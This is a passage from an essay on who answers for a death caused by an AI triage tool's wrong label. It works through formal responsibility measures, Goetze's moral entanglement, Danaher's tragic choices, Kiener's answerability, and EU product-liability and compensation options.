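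Another measure they describe does apply to single events. It gives a person a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her choice decisive. In the earlier example of two silent nurses whose objections were both needed to change a label, each scores one half, because one change (the other nurse objecting) would have made her choice decisive. If one nurse's objection would have been enough, she scores 1. The board also scores 1 if the patient would have lived had it not bought the tool, and so does the developer if he would have lived had it not built the tool. When the nurse, the board and the developer all score 1, the scores are little help in dividing the blame.

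*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on collaboration between people and AI, argues that even a detailed record of everyone's contributions cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

The entropy measure is more useful before anything goes wrong. Douer and Meyer repeat an example of a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. She is formally part of the decision, but her share of responsibility is practically 0. A hospital that found a similarly low share for its nurses should not simply try to raise it, because it could do so by asking them to reverse labels at random.

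### Who could have prevented it

Game theory can be used to analyze responsibility for a single outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* considers people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what everyone before them has done. A person is counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the people after her did. The paper defines a responsibility gap as a bad outcome for which nobody is counterfactually responsible, and diffusion as one for which two or more people are.

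This is a strict version of the control condition, because someone who could have made a death much less likely, but could not have ruled it out, does not count as responsible. So a formal gap does not always mean that nobody deserves blame.

Suppose two factories each have 10 kg of a pollutant, and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish in a river. If both dump their waste, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so responsibility is diffused. The paper's example of a responsibility gap is a prisoner on death row who can be spared only if a clemency board and the state governor both agree. The board refuses first, and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his life, because the governor might have refused too. Once the board had refused, the governor could not save him, so neither is counterfactually responsible.

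The order in which people act can change who is responsible. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman in the same colour, but they all pick different colours. If they chose at the same time, no one could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann chose first, either man could have matched her, so both men are responsible. If she chose last, she could have matched either man, so she alone is responsible.

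The person who acts last does not have to worry about what anyone else will do, so she is more likely to have an option that is certain to work. In a hospital, that person is usually the nurse. The definition can therefore lead us back to the operator nearest to the harm, which is a problem for a theory of blame.

The paper's main results concern how hard it is to check a decision chain for these problems. To rule out a gap, we have to confirm that, for every way things could go wrong, someone had an option that would have prevented it whatever happened next. The paper proves that no efficient general method exists for ruling out either gaps or diffusion, assuming the usual conjectures about what computers can do quickly. Ruling out gaps is harder than ruling out diffusion, but surprisingly, ruling out both together is no harder than ruling out diffusion alone. The difficulty matters little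 for three people with two options each, who have only eight combinations of choices, but each further yes-or-no choice doubles that number.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that avoiding diffusion can require giving one person the power to decide alone. Their definition covers responsibility for every outcome, good or bad. For example, if the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. The paper proves that a procedure in which people act in turn can rule out such diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can choose any outcome alone. With only two people, one of them must have this power from the start. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*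 (2025) shows that the same kind of dictatorship is necessary to avoid gaps when everyone knows what has already happened.

A hospital is mainly concerned with responsibility for harm. If we count only bad outcomes, many ordinary procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion, so the hospital does not need a dictator. But making one person responsible for each harm is not necessarily fair, since that person might always be the nurse.

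### The triage case as a decision tree

A simple version of the triage case has three decisions:

1. The developer either fixes the tool's weakness with patients like the one who died or sells the tool as it is. If it fixes the weakness, he gets the right label and lives.
2. The board puts either two nurses or one on the shift.
3. If there are two nurses, the one who sees the patient has time to examine him. If she does, he lives, and if she only confirms the label, he dies. If there is only one nurse, she has no time to examine him, and he dies.

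Refusing to buy the tool is not one of the board's options here because nurses working alone also miss emergencies, so refusing would not have guaranteed his survival.

The table shows who is counterfactually responsible for the death if the developer sells the faulty tool. The last column covers a weakness that no reasonable testing would have found, so the developer could not have fixed it.

| Staffing and the nurse's choice | The developer could have fixed the tool | The developer could not have fixed it |
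|---|---|---|
| Two nurses, and the nurse confirms the label without examining the patient | The developer and the nurse (diffusion) | The nurse |
| One nurse, who has no time to examine the patient | The developer | No one (a gap) |

If the nurse has no time to check, she has no share of the responsibility in either column. This fits the earlier conclusion that it would be unfair to blame her for a check she could not make.

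The result for the board is much less plausible. The board is not counterfactually responsible in any of the four cases, even when it left the nurse without time to do her job. Hiring a second nurse would not have guaranteed the patient's survival, because that nurse might have confirmed the label without looking.

### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to hold the board responsible after all. A person has second-order responsibility if there is a responsibility gap and she could have guaranteed that there would be none. In their example, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. Assigning the paper to a reviewer would have made that reviewer responsible, so if the committee chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for the gap.

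If the developer could not have fixed the tool and there was only one nurse, the board is in the same position as the chair. Had the board hired two nurses, either the patient would have lived or the nurse would have been responsible for his death, so the board is second-order responsible.

An alternative is to hold a group responsible if its members could have prevented the harm together. The board and the nurse could have saved the patient if the board had hired a second nurse and the first nurse had then examined him. But it would be odd to blame a group that includes the nurse, who had no time to examine anyone. Second-order responsibility correctly places responsibility on the board alone.

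There can also be a gap at the second order, and someone may have third-order responsibility for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that this series of gaps always ends if each person acts once, in a fixed sequence. With three people, someone is responsible at the third order or below, provided some combination of their choices would have prevented the harm. They also show that checking whether a given order is enough to close every gap becomes harder as the order rises.

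This seems to mean that someone can always be held responsible for avoidable harm. However, the definition assigns second-order responsibility only if nobody is responsible at the first order. Suppose again that there was one nurse, but that the developer could have fixed the tool. The developer is then counterfactually responsible, so there is no gap, and the board has no responsibility of any order, even though it made the same staffing decision as before. A hospital should use the tree to find where nobody will be able to stop a wrong label, not as a complete list of who was at fault.

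### What the models leave out

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises psychological theories in which mental states, control and mitigating circumstances all affect blame. The formal models mostly include only causation and control.

These calculations leave out much of what people knew. In the decision tree, the nurse on a well-staffed shift could have saved the patient by examining him, but the tree doesn't show whether she had any reason to examine him in particular. The nurse working alone avoids blame only because the tree assumes she had no time to examine him. The model also assumes that the nurse knows every earlier decision, including the developer's decision to sell a faulty tool.

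The models also count any option that would have worked, however much time or money it would have taken. Relaxing the requirement that an option be guaranteed to work does not solve this. Jiang and Naumov mention other researchers who ask whether a person failed to take the option most effective at preventing the outcome. Under that test, the board would be responsible for hiring one nurse instead of two, which seems right, but also for hiring two instead of twenty.

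The models also don't account for whether someone had a good reason to take a risk. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* describes how one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. By the paper's definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have avoided it by driving on, and the lorry driver is not. But the uncle was trying to obey the law, and if anyone was to blame, it was probably the lorry driver for following too closely. The model cannot take the decision to follow that closely into account because it starts after that decision was made.

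The definition also faces a well-known objection. These papers take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the principle that a person is morally responsible only if she could have done otherwise, but he stated it in 1969 to argue against it. Suppose the nurse carelessly confirms the label of a man who looks seriously ill. Unknown to her, a supervisor would have restored the label if she had changed it. She could not have saved the man, so she is not counterfactually responsible for his death. But the supervisor never intervened, and she was just as careless as she would have been without him there.

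## If nobody was at fault, should someone answer for the harm anyway?

Even if the developer, the board and the nurse all take due care, the tool will still make some errors. Suppose the death in the triage case followed one of these errors, and no reasonable check would have shown that the patient's label was wrong. The negligence reply can't settle this case, because nobody was negligent.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post Responsibility Era?* (2022) asks why we should care about a responsibility gap if it means only that there is nobody to blame. Even if we call the death an accident, the family may want someone to explain what happened, apologise, pay for what they have lost and try to stop it from happening again. A person can owe them any of these without deserving blame. Philosophers use the word "answerability" for the kind of responsibility that lets others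 demand an explanation or justification.

### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a war, but think he overlooked a way to arrange this. A senior military or political figure could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons do. Her signature might be her only causal link to a particular killing.

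This is less strange than it sounds, because people create connections by agreement all the time. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way. Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating works similarly, since a group can simply decide who will carry the blame. They think informed consent makes the difference. The person who signs knows what she is accepting, and in return she gets the prestige of a high office. (They do not endorse the weapons, and claim only that someone could fairly accept responsibility if armies used them.)

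Since signing would be a condition of the office, an officer who refused would have to give up the post. This would put some pressure on her, but probably not unfairly if she has other posts to choose from. A hospital could ask the same of a chief executive when it hires her. Asking the nurse to sign would be unfair, because she would get no prestige in return and might be unable to afford to lose her job. If she signed for that reason, the hospital would have chosen its scapegoat in advance.

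Even a free and well-informed signature may not make the signer liable to blame and punishment, contrary to what Champagne and Tonkens say. Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* that if the commander was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she wasn't, blame is inappropriate, and her signature can't change that, just as people can't make it fitting to hate them by announcing that they deserve hatred.

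The dilemma depends on the claim that blame requires fault. Kiener defends this claim by going through the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think blame is a negative moral judgement, others a feeling such as resentment, and others a change in how we relate to the person. He argues that on each theory, fault distinguishes blame from mere sadness or disappointment. He argues that punishment also requires fault, because a criminal sentence expresses blame.

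This seems right, and it explains what is wrong with one of Champagne and Tonkens's comparisons. They point out that patients take on some responsibility when they consent to a risky procedure. But the patient accepts a possible loss to himself and gives up some of his right to complain about it. He isn't guilty of anything if the operation goes wrong. This kind of consent could commit a commander to resign or pay compensation, but it could not make her guilty of a war crime.

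Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof that they were blameworthy, which is called strict liability. Kiener considers whether a commander could accept strict liability in advance, and gives three reasons why it suits war crimes badly. It is normally for minor regulatory offences, and killing people who have surrendered is not minor. It usually puts the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, but the commander is not the main beneficiary of the weapons. Finally, most strict liability offences carry no serious stigma, while a war crimes conviction would ruin the commander's reputation.

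### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener thinks people can make themselves responsible in a weaker sense. If you tell a friend she may borrow your car, saying so gives her permission. Similarly, he argues, a person can make herself answerable for harm caused by an AI system by communicating, before or after the harm, that she is doing so. This does not make her blameworthy, and Kiener accepts that the effect may be limited.

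The chair of the hospital board could meet the family and tell them that she will answer for the death. They could then go back to her with questions and complain if she avoided answering. Without this commitment, the hospital might refer the family to the developer, which might refer them back.

The weakness is that nobody has to volunteer. People who expect difficult questions may be the least willing to come forward, and a hospital that wants a volunteer may pressure somebody junior. If taking responsibility works like giving permission, that pressure should undermine it. A friend who threatens you until you agree to lend her your car does not have your permission to borrow it. Similarly, a nurse who accepts responsibility because her manager has hinted at trouble with her contract has not made herself answerable.

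In a later book, Kiener (2025) defends "strict moral answerability", which does not depend on fault. The book starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think it odd if he reacted to the death as a passer-by might.

The philosopher Elinor Mason has a narrower account of taking responsibility, which Gogoshin (2024) describes in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. Mason thinks we can take responsibility for acts we did not fully control, such as those that come from an unconscious bias, but does not think we have a duty to do so. The account covers only a person's own actions. The nurse could therefore take responsibility for confirming the label, but the developer could not take responsibility for the label, because the tool's output was not the developer's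 action. The account is also meant for personal relationships, such as those between friends or partners, so it is a poor way to decide what a software company owes a stranger.

Gogoshin also mentions Daniel Dennett's more practical idea that people who take responsibility even for accidents have fewer of them, because they look for ways to increase their control. This gives the board a reason to investigate a death that was nobody's fault. The board may find a warning sign that nobody knew to look for, which might make the next such death avoidable.

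### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that some people must take responsibility even if they don't volunteer. In his example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

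Goetze calls the parents' connection to what the child did "moral entanglement". It exists when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The child acted on his own, but his parents did much to make him the sort of child he is. Pet owners are in a similar position, as are employees of a company that pollutes a river. Entanglement produces obligations when it is strong, but only some reason to act when it is weak.

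A machine learning system may largely program itself, but people still choose its training data and goals, adjust its settings and decide when it is good enough to use. Goetze thinks these choices entangle computing professionals with what they build. In his view, they are not to blame for harm they could not foresee, but they should still apologise, explain, offer compensation where possible and correct the system. They may also take some credit when the system does good, as proud parents do for their children. He applies the same reasoning to the people who authorise and use an autonomous weapon, so in a hospital it would extend to the board.

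This account fits the triage case better than a blank check does, because it allows that people can owe repair without being guilty. It also avoids the difficulty about volunteers. Pressure matters less, because asking people to do what they already owe is not unfair in itself. It would become unfair if a company made one programmer apologise in public for a product that 200 people built, or expected her to pay the family herself.

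Goetze's account of what makes entanglement strong is less convincing. He says entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. But a board member may attend four meetings a year and hardly think of herself as a hospital director, while the nurse may have wanted to be a nurse since childhood. By this measure, the nurse would owe the family more than the board member who voted to buy the tool. A programmer could also reduce what she owed by not caring about her work. A better measure would be how much a person's decisions shaped what the machine did and where it was used.

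### Tragic choices

Some philosophers think we shouldn't always try to fill a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a gap can relieve people of a burden they should not have to bear. He is writing about tragic choices, in which a person cannot meet one moral obligation without failing another that is just as real. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She may have good reasons for her choice and still feel that she failed the patient who died.

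Danaher takes an explanation of this feeling from Bernard Williams. When two obligations conflict, the one you don't fulfil remains, much as an unfulfilled desire can. If you want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had gone to New York. By contrast, if you believe you got married on a Friday and then find out it was a Saturday, nothing remains of the old belief.

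People may cope with this by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, or by facing it and accepting responsibility for their choice, which Danaher calls "responsibilisation". They may also hand the choice to somebody else, but then that person has to live with it. Danaher compares that person to Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but delegating to it only relieves people if we don't then trace responsibility for the outcome back to them.

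Danaher sets conditions for delegating a choice to a system. The system must be reliable, the choice must really be tragic, and people should be able to discuss the decision to delegate beforehand. People should also keep making enough hard decisions themselves to stay good at it.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers would be responsible for the result if they divided a budget between treatments themselves, so it is hard to see why they should be any less responsible for letting a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice puts some moral distance between a person and the outcome. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field are responsible for going to her, but not for how she divides it. He adds that people often shouldn't be held responsible for tragic choices, even those they make themselves.

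The farmers can ask the arbitrator for her reasons and hold her responsible if she took a bribe, but the managers can't do either with a machine. And if people who make tragic choices don't deserve blame, we could stop blaming them without using machines. Danaher hopes machines will help break the habit of blaming them, which is possible but speculative.

Delegating a decision probably doesn't remove the burden either. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute for security studies, describes a commander who must decide whether to use AI. If she delegates lethal decisions, she may be abdicating her responsibility, but if she refuses a system that could have reduced civilian deaths, she accepts avoidable harm. She has something to regret either way. The hospital board faces a milder version of this choice if its nurses would miss four emergencies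 without the tool and two with it.

Danaher treats medical triage as a standard example of a tragic choice. In the case of the nurse's patient, the tragic choice was where to set the cut-off for low priority, because a stricter setting protects some patients by making others wait. Danaher's argument might therefore spare whoever set the cut-off some guilt. But the tool was wrong about how ill this man was, which did not involve weighing his life against another's, so the argument gives us no reason to leave that mistake unexplained.

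### Why it is bad to be responsible for wrongdoing

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) offer an argument that doesn't depend on tragic choices. They imagine a government that must decide whether officials or an AI system will process applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number of mistakes, and each mistake would deny someone money they are owed. Some of the officials would be responsible for wronging applicants, but if the system decided instead, nobody would have wronged the applicants and they would be no worse off. So the government has at least some reason to use the system.

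They think being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, partly because of consequences such as guilt, dismissal or the loss of friends. More controversially, they think it is bad in itself. Suppose your daughter and another girl die in a fight that one of them wrongly started, while the other only defended herself. You find evidence of who the attacker was, and nobody else will ever see it. You would still hope, for your daughter's sake, that it was not her.

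The example is persuasive, but an attack is very different from a clerical error. The difference also affects their reply to the objection that a machine takes away people's chance to do good as well as wrong. They compare someone who judges two job applications correctly with someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth candidate out of racial prejudice. If each correct decision earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 10, both would score 20. Most of us would rather be the first person, so they conclude that avoiding wrong decisions can matter more than making correct ones. But this may only show that racism is especially bad. If the fourth decision were an honest mistake, it would be much less clear which person we would rather be.

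Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome gaps, one that other reasons may outweigh. In the version of the triage case where everyone took due care, there is no wrongdoing to spare anyone from. The nurse may still suffer if people wrongly hold her responsible. Removing her from the decision would probably reduce that suffering, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice an obviously ill patient.

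### The retribution gap and the claims of victims

In 2016, Danaher worried about the opposite danger. As Gogoshin summarises his argument, the public relies on the law to manage its desire to see wrongdoers punished. When a machine causes serious harm and nobody deserves punishment, the law may be unable to do this, and people may lose trust in it. Danaher called this a "retribution gap".

Gogoshin thinks we should resist the desire for retribution, and reports that the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld has tried to debunk the intuitions behind it. She also cites Königs's reply that penalties can satisfy the public's wish for justice even if their purpose is to prevent future harm. That reply works well for careless companies, but less well when no reasonable check would have found the error, because a fine can't encourage a developer to make checks that nobody could reasonably expect.

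Danaher first expected people to keep looking for a culprit after a tragic outcome, but in his later argument he hopes that we can learn to accept the outcome without looking for one. So far, the experiments on blame support the earlier view, since participants were willing to blame even an autonomous weapon. If a hospital says only that nobody was at fault, some people will probably blame the nurse.

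The desire for retribution can't justify blaming an innocent nurse, but the family has claims that don't depend on it. The hospital owes them an explanation whether or not anyone was careless, because it knows what happened to the patient and the family doesn't. They also have a good claim to compensation. If the tool halves the number of missed emergencies, patients as a group benefit, and it seems unfair for one family to bear the loss alone.

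### What the law can do without blame

Danaher cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes a "compensation gap", in which nobody pays for the harm, from a gap in blame. The law has several ways to make someone pay without finding that they behaved badly.

- Strict liability applies to dangerous activities such as using explosives, and often to damage done by a person's animals. The victim has to show that the activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.
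- Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm done by another, as when an employer pays for what an employee did at work. The employer need not be at fault, but in most legal systems the employee must have done something wrong.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took care.

Ordinary fault liability would give the family nothing, because nobody breached a duty of care. Vicarious liability wouldn't help either, since the nurse did nothing wrong and the tool is not an employee. A strict liability rule for medical AI would help, if their country had one. Otherwise, they would have to show that the tool was defective.

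It may be difficult to call a machine defective when it did what it was designed to do. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, give the example of a drone that lands on someone to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft, as its makers intended. The developer of the triage tool could similarly say that it promised no more than 2% of low-priority labels would be wrong, and kept its promise.

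The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A tool that the hospital already uses would fall under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists, provided the victim has shown that it is likely.

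The family might lose even under the new directive. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. This is harder for a developer to prove than reasonable care, because an error could pass every reasonable check and still have been discoverable with enough effort.

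The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume, unless the defendant proved otherwise, that a party's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did. The directive would not have helped this family, because it applied only to claims based on fault.

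Insurance can spread the cost, but ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable. Danaher suggests using social insurance funds for unexpected harm from machines, so that victims get money without anyone being held liable.

Such a fund might be cheap. Suppose one in 20 of the tool's errors can't be found by any reasonable check. With two errors a shift, the hospital would have one such error every ten shifts. If 1% of them caused a death, as in the earlier figures, there would be one such death every 1,000 shifts. Paying the family $1 million would cost an average of $1,000 a shift, or $5 for each of the 200 patients, before administrative costs. The fund could charge developers less for tools that made fewer errors, so they would still have a financial reason to improve them.

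### When payment and moral responsibility come apart

People often use "liability gap" to mean that nobody has to pay. Custers and colleagues think this is too broad. If lightning strikes someone, nobody is liable, and usually nothing is wrong with that. If a drone falls on someone, people chose to fly it and created the danger, so it may be wrong to leave the victim without compensation. They define a liability gap as a situation in which legal liability does not match moral responsibility, and they distinguish four types. Each could arise from a death in the triage case:

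- No one is liable. The tool kept to its published error rate and everyone took care, so the family bears the whole loss, although the board and the developer knowingly accepted the risk.
- The wrong person is liable. The nurse pays because her name is on the record, although she could not have found the error.
- Several parties are liable, and all escape. The hospital says the tool was faulty, the developer says the hospital misused it, and the family runs out of money before a court decides.
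- Different legal systems compete. The developer complied with the law in its own country, and the family cannot sue it effectively in theirs.

By this definition, there is not necessarily a gap when a developer pays without being to blame. Custers and colleagues think someone can be responsible because they were at fault, because they were able to prevent the harm, or because they benefit from the activity. The developer earns money from every label, including the wrong ones, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the cost.

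They suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. This would make it harder for the hospital and the developer to escape liability by blaming each other, but it would be hard on the nurse, who owed the patient a duty of care and fulfilled it. Their other suggestion, partial liability, is better for her because someone could be responsible for reporting a problem without being responsible for solving it. They acknowledge that wider liability might discourage innovation and would not close every gap.

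Payment can't do everything an apology does. Goetze complains that strict liability "solves the wrong problem", since it does not tell us how to treat the person who pays. A family might receive a cheque from an insurer and never hear from anyone at the hospital. Fear of liability can make this worse if lawyers advise staff to say nothing. The law can give people some protection when they apologise. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

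### The triage death that nobody could have prevented

The table applies each view to the death of a patient whose wrong label no reasonable check would have caught.

| View | Is anyone to blame? | What the family can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Champagne and Tonkens, by analogy | Only someone senior who freely agreed to this in advance | A person to blame, if anyone signed |
| Kiener | No | Answers from anyone who chooses to take responsibility, even after the death |
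| Goetze | No | An apology, an explanation, repair and perhaps compensation from the developer's staff and the board |
| Danaher | No | Money from a social insurance fund, though the wrong label was not itself a tragic choice |
| Munch and colleagues | No | Nothing in particular, since their argument is about what is bad for wrongdoers |
| The EU's new product liability rules | The rules do not say | Money from the developer, if the tool was defective and no defence applies |

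There is someone to blame only under a blank check, and that person is blamed for having signed, not for being at fault. The duties Goetze describes would serve the family better, along with a payment they can get without winning a lawsuit. The board should give the explanation, because it decided to accept the risk and has the records. The developer should find out why the tool failed and tell every other hospital that uses it.

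The nurse is in the position of Williams's lorry driver. She may feel terrible about the patient's death and want to tell the family so, and the hospital should let her. But it should not ask her to accept responsibility on its behalf, particularly if she might reasonably worry that refusing would affect her job.
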